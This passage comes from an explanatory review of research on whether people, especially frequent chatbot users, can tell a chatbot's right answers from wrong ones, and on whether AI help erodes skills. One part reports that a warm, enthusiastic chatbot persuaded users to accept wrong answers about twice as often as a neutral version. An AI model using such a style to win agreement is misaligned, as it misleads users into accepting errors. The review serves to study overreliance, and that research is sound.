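| Self-rated literacy | Overestimation, studies 1 / 2 | Discrimination, studies 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
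| Technical understanding | 0.21 / 0.20 | −0.10 / −0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.03 / −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.05 / −0.15 |

People who claimed more technical understanding expected to score higher but did not. The effect is small. In the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in claimed technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for someone at the average.

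Fernandes and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may encourage people to think they are better than average. A more mundane explanation is that some people rate themselves generously on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test scores. The researchers acknowledge that self-reported literacy may not translate into skill. Their background questions covered age, occupation and previous attempts at the LSAT, but not how often people used chatbots. The practical application scale comes closest to measuring experience, and it had no reliable link with overestimation in either study.

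### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked about frequency of use. Just over half of their 199 participants used chatbots daily. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or open any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

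People still relied too much on the chatbot even though checking was easy. The odds of a correct final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person rather than the question. Eighty-two people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one.

The researchers left frequency of use out of their main analysis because it was correlated with chatbot literacy (0.41) and with trust in chatbots (0.33). They measured literacy by asking how well people knew seven terms, including "token", "transformer" and "hallucination". The next table shows the odds ratio for a correct final answer when each factor was one standard deviation higher. Figures marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

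| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.86* | 1.51 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| Thinking the question hard for a chatbot | 0.21 | 2.48 |
| Number of other AI sources opened | 1.70 | 1.12* |
| Number of other web pages opened | 0.87* | 1.08* |

People who discriminate better should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. People who trusted the chatbot more accepted more answers of both kinds. Those who suspected that a question was too hard for the chatbot accepted fewer of both, and so rejected many right answers. Literacy came closest to improving discrimination. It raised people's odds of being right by half when the chatbot was wrong, and did not reliably lower them when the chatbot was right. Literacy did not predict whether people checked answers, so Yazan and colleagues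 suggest that it helped them evaluate what they found.

Frequent use might make little difference because the literacy and trust that accompany it have opposing effects when the chatbot is wrong. By the same figures, someone one standard deviation above average in frequency of use would tend to be 0.41 standard deviations higher in literacy and 0.33 higher in trust. When the chatbot is wrong, the extra literacy would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.18 and the extra trust by about 0.88. Together they would multiply the odds by 1.05, almost no change. This rough calculation ignores any other effect of use, but it shows how people could become more knowledgeable and more trusting without judging answers any better.

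Participants rated their trust in the chatbot after the task, so those who had caught its errors had reason to report less trust. The researchers also treated one defensible chatbot answer as wrong. They counted 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but acknowledge that a slightly different reading of the question gives 2000, the chatbot's answer.

People who opened more AI sources were more accurate overall, whereas opening more web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a chatbot against another AI tool. But in their follow-up analysis, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than they usually did, so the habit may be more common among people who are good at such questions. AI sources also did not reliably help when the chatbot was wrong. The test put web search at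 a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked questions with conflicting sources and taken the wrong options from misleading search results.

### Heavy users and planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in AI output have usually studied factors other than users' experience with chatbots. Some experiments tabulated in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) varied warnings, explanations or expressions of doubt. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and found that people who accepted more of it kept referring back to the answers as they worked.

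The closest test of heavy users used advice with a missing step instead of a false statement. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could ask for GPT-4's advice, but the researchers had secretly removed an important step from it. That step appeared in 30% of plans made without the advice and 15% of those made with it.

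People who used generative AI more often wrote plans that followed the advice more closely, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The analysis of frequency did not cover the missing step, so we don't know whether heavy users overlooked it more. Following the advice was reasonable, because plans made with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. People who declined advice were more confident planners, which may explain part of the difference in who included the missing step.

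There is little evidence from scored judgments that heavy chatbot use harms calibration. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes confidence calibration, but none of the experiments described here shows this by comparing heavy and light users. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tested 704 people, those who had practised with ordinary AI help predicted their scores on a later test about as well as those who had practised without it (AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance). However, this experiment measured how well people judged their own answers, not a chatbot's.

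### Recognising a chatbot's style

Frequent use seems to help some people recognise text written by AI. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles came from a person or a language model. On the first 60 articles, five people who often used AI for writing recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The other four, who used AI only for other tasks or not at all, recognised 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles. Their accuracy was no better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

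The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles they judged in total, although nobody had told them which of their answers were right. Individually, they were less dependable. One treated informal language as a sign of a human author and recognised 87% of GPT-4o's articles, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model that wrote more casually.

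Five people cannot represent frequent users in general. Russell and colleagues found one of them by chance, then looked for four others with a similar background, so skill as an editor or writer may matter as much as time spent with AI. In a larger study, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages and asked which one a person had written. How often participants used AI did not reliably predict their success. The estimates were imprecise, but even at the most favourable end of the range, accuracy would rise from 55% at the bottom of the frequency scale to about 76% at the top.

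Feedback made a clearer difference. People who immediately learned whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. People without feedback were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain, and feedback made people's most confident answers much more accurate. The frequent users in Russell's study may have had something like this feedback for years, because anyone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that the chatbot wrote it, though they don't automatically find out whether its claims are true.

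### Why style does not expose false claims

A cue helps someone judge an answer only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, or the reverse:

**odds that the answer is right after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)**

Suppose a chatbot is right nine times in ten, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If the word "crucial" appears in 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, seeing the word doesn't change those odds. A cue that appears in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would double the odds to 18 to 1, raising the probability that the answer is right from 90% to about 95%.

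The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study relied mostly on clues to who wrote a text. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Some also noticed stilted quotations, or that people in AI articles were often called Emily or Sarah. These details help show whether an AI wrote the text, which a chatbot's user already knows. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important clue for their readers.

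A chatbot's style can also mislead users. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that was warm and enthusiastic whether its answers were right or wrong. When it was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version.

Medical studies show that recognising a chatbot's answer and judging its accuracy are separate skills. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to questions about medication. Beginners recognised 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers, while advanced and expert evaluators recognised all 70. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long, which may have made them easier to recognise. Two other investigators had to check the answers separately for factual errors. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*,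 35 readers correctly identified the author in 70% of comparisons, and knowing the topic made no significant difference.

### What predicts good judgment

None of these studies shows that frequent use helps people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They don't rule it out, because Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models and Colombatto and colleagues related it only to requesting and following advice. Colombatto and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether frequent users were more likely to overlook the missing step.

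Knowledge of how models work was associated with more right answers when Yazan's chatbot was wrong, but also with greater overestimation in both LSAT studies and weaker discrimination in one. These results are compatible, because someone can catch a few more errors than average and still overestimate how many they caught. The questionnaires also measured different things. Knowing the word "hallucination" may remind a user to doubt an answer, while a general belief that one understands AI may make doubt less likely.

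Knowledge of the subject seems more likely to help, although no study here compares it directly with the other two. People mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, which, as Jones and colleagues point out, makes it hard for them to notice errors. In coding logs, people who know the subject of their task succeed more often. Feeling familiar with a subject is different from knowing it, and Yazan's participants who felt more familiar with the topics were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Average self-rated familiarity across all participants was only about 2 out of 7.

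## Whether long use weakens the ability to check

People who know a subject are more likely to notice a wrong answer about it, and they keep that knowledge partly by using it. Someone who hands a kind of task to a chatbot gets less practice at it and may become worse at spotting errors in it. They then see less evidence of how often the chatbot fails. Unlike habitual acceptance, this could worsen calibration even in a user who checks as often as ever.

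Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user checks 100 of its answers. At first the user recognises 70% of the errors, finds seven, and concludes that the chatbot is right 93% of the time. After a year of delegating, the user recognises only 40%, finds four, and concludes that it is right 96% of the time. The user's overestimate has doubled from 3 percentage points to 6, although the chatbot and the number of checks are the same. This damage to calibration depends on the user not noticing the loss of skill, since a user who knew they now recognised only 40% of errors could infer from the four they found that there were about ten.

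It also depends on the kind of check. Almost anyone can open a link to see whether an article exists, but finding a flaw in a contract or a program takes expertise.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who keep using AI agents lose skills and so oversee the agents less well, and that beginners may never acquire those skills. Experiments have tested whether AI help reduces learning, and a few studies have looked for loss of existing skills. None of the studies described here tracked whether people who lost skills then changed how often they expected a chatbot to be right.

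### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete, correct code on request. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

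The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test the skill closest to catching a chatbot's mistakes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by resolving these errors.

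Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
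| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been more able or more curious. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to fix or confirm their code, and many chatbot users check answers similarly, by asking the chatbot again.

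The experiment measured how much people learned in about an hour, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Participants in the AI group seem to have been partly aware of the problem. They rated their own learning lower, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. A programmer who knows about these gaps can be more careful with code that uses the library.

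### A month of judging news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, held two weeks apart, and 67 completed all three and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four headlines, each paired with an image, were real or fake, discussed each pair with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged it again. They then judged new pairs without help.

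| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after discussing them with the AI | +21 points on average |
| New items judged just after using the AI, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged before using the AI, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The bottom row is the better measure of lasting skill because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. The decline in that row could be due to chance. The larger drop appeared at the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or fatigue contributed to it, and that people partly recovered between sessions. They nevertheless warn in their abstract that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", but these results are too weak to support that warning.

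Nearly all of the drop came from fake items. According to the published trends, accuracy just after using the AI fell over the month by about 26 points on fakes and 3 points on real news. If people had become more willing to believe everything, they should have done better on the real items, unless they were already getting nearly all of them right. They may have become worse at recognising fakes, or the later fakes may have been harder, since the study had only 49 items. No comparison group judged news for a month without AI, and Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that this makes it hard to blame the AI for the decline.

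Rani and colleagues judged from participants' comments that 18 of the 67 had come to believe the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. The researchers describe this as growing confidence alongside falling performance, which would damage calibration. But they compared these 18 people's comments with the whole group's scores, so some of the 18 may have improved. The researchers recorded participants' confidence in every judgment and have released the data, so others could check whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

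An earlier experiment by the same team found that talking to an AI neither improved nor weakened people's ability to spot visual misinformation on their own. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people raised their accuracy from about 60% to 90% by talking to an AI, then scored 60% again on new items without it.

### Skills that people already had

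The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from medicine and concerns image-analysis software. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

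*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes cancer-care staff who felt they had become worse at manual treatment planning and quality-checking since they began using AI. The evidence is mostly staff accounts and an informal workshop exercise.

Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students weren't randomly assigned to adopt AI, so attributing these changes to AI assumes that adopters would otherwise have progressed like the students they were compared with. Surveys that question people only once provide even weaker evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that such surveys link heavier AI use to poorer critical thinking but don't establish a decline.

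### Accepting wrong answers with knowledge intact

People can miss errors without having lost any skill. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

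The table shows how often they did so. In some conditions of the last three experiments, people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
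| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so those with AI evidently gave up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In Experiment 2, their average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, confidence still nearly doubled, from 37.7 to 73.5. If we read the ratings as percentages, the unpaid groups were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and 67 points with it. This comparison is rough because people were asked how confident they were, not for a probability.

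The payments reduced people's reliance on the AI. In Experiment 2, participants requested its advice for 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In Experiments 3 and 4, people with AI also said "I don't know" more often when money was at stake. But the difference between people with and without AI did not shrink significantly in any of the three experiments.

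This effect comes from having access to AI within one session, not from long use. Participants didn't lose any knowledge of films during the experiment, and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changed people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. A veteran user who accepts many wrong answers might still be able to catch them when it matters, so researchers have to test people without AI before concluding that they have lost a skill. The size of the effect also depends on the study's unusual questions. When Marcoccia's team tried GPT-5.5 and other leading models, the models often got all but the hardest question right, and deferring to a model that is usually right makes more sense.

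### When AI help improved later unaided work

Whether a chatbot harms learning can depend on how it is designed. Trattner's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school maths students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Trattner adds that a version designed to guide students through the work largely avoided this harm.

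In some studies, people did better on their own after getting help from AI. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who received guidance on using a language model with others who used one freely or not at all. On one quiz taken without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than the unrestricted group, though chance could explain the second difference. The researchers call these results exploratory. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning not cheating* that AI assistance can improve people's skills instead of holding them back. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises. People made better decisions on their own afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with the one they were likely to make than if it had explained only its own choice.

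One difference is whether the AI did the part of the work that people later had to do alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solving fractions could type "answer?" and get the solution. Once the AI was gone, they did worse than a control group and gave up more readily. By contrast, the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant only about concepts still had to write the code and fix their own errors. The effect of using AI also depends on what people would do without it. Shen and Tamkin compared AI with working through a problem, which is a good way to learn, but some AI users would otherwise have skipped the task or copied from a website.

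Making people think before they see the AI's answer may not be enough to protect their ability to check claims. Trattner reports a study in which 552 Americans practised judging health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, and another had to examine evidence and commit to a judgment before seeing it. A third group practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged new claims without AI. The group that had committed first did no better than the group that had seen the verdict first, and the estimate slightly favoured the verdict-first group (p = 0.052).

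Good results with AI also don't reliably predict how well people do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board game players with AI help finished with an average of 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. The AI group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help, and those who had done best with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). A user who judges their expertise by the quality of their assisted work could therefore overestimate how many errors they would notice.

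Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task, which is only part of being able to check it. A student who writes better after practising with AI may still miss an invented quotation, and someone who has forgotten how to write a formula may still notice that its result is absurd. To find out whether lost skill distorts people's beliefs about how often a chatbot is right, researchers would have to give them answers with known errors at the start and again after months of use. Each time, they would record which errors people caught without AI, how many they thought they had missed, and how often they expected the chatbot to be right.

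One physicist among the cancer-care staff had already started something similar on a small scale. Each week, colleagues tried to predict the AI's treatment plan before running the AI, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Predicting exercised their own planning skills, and a large difference between a prediction and the AI's plan gave them a reason to check both.
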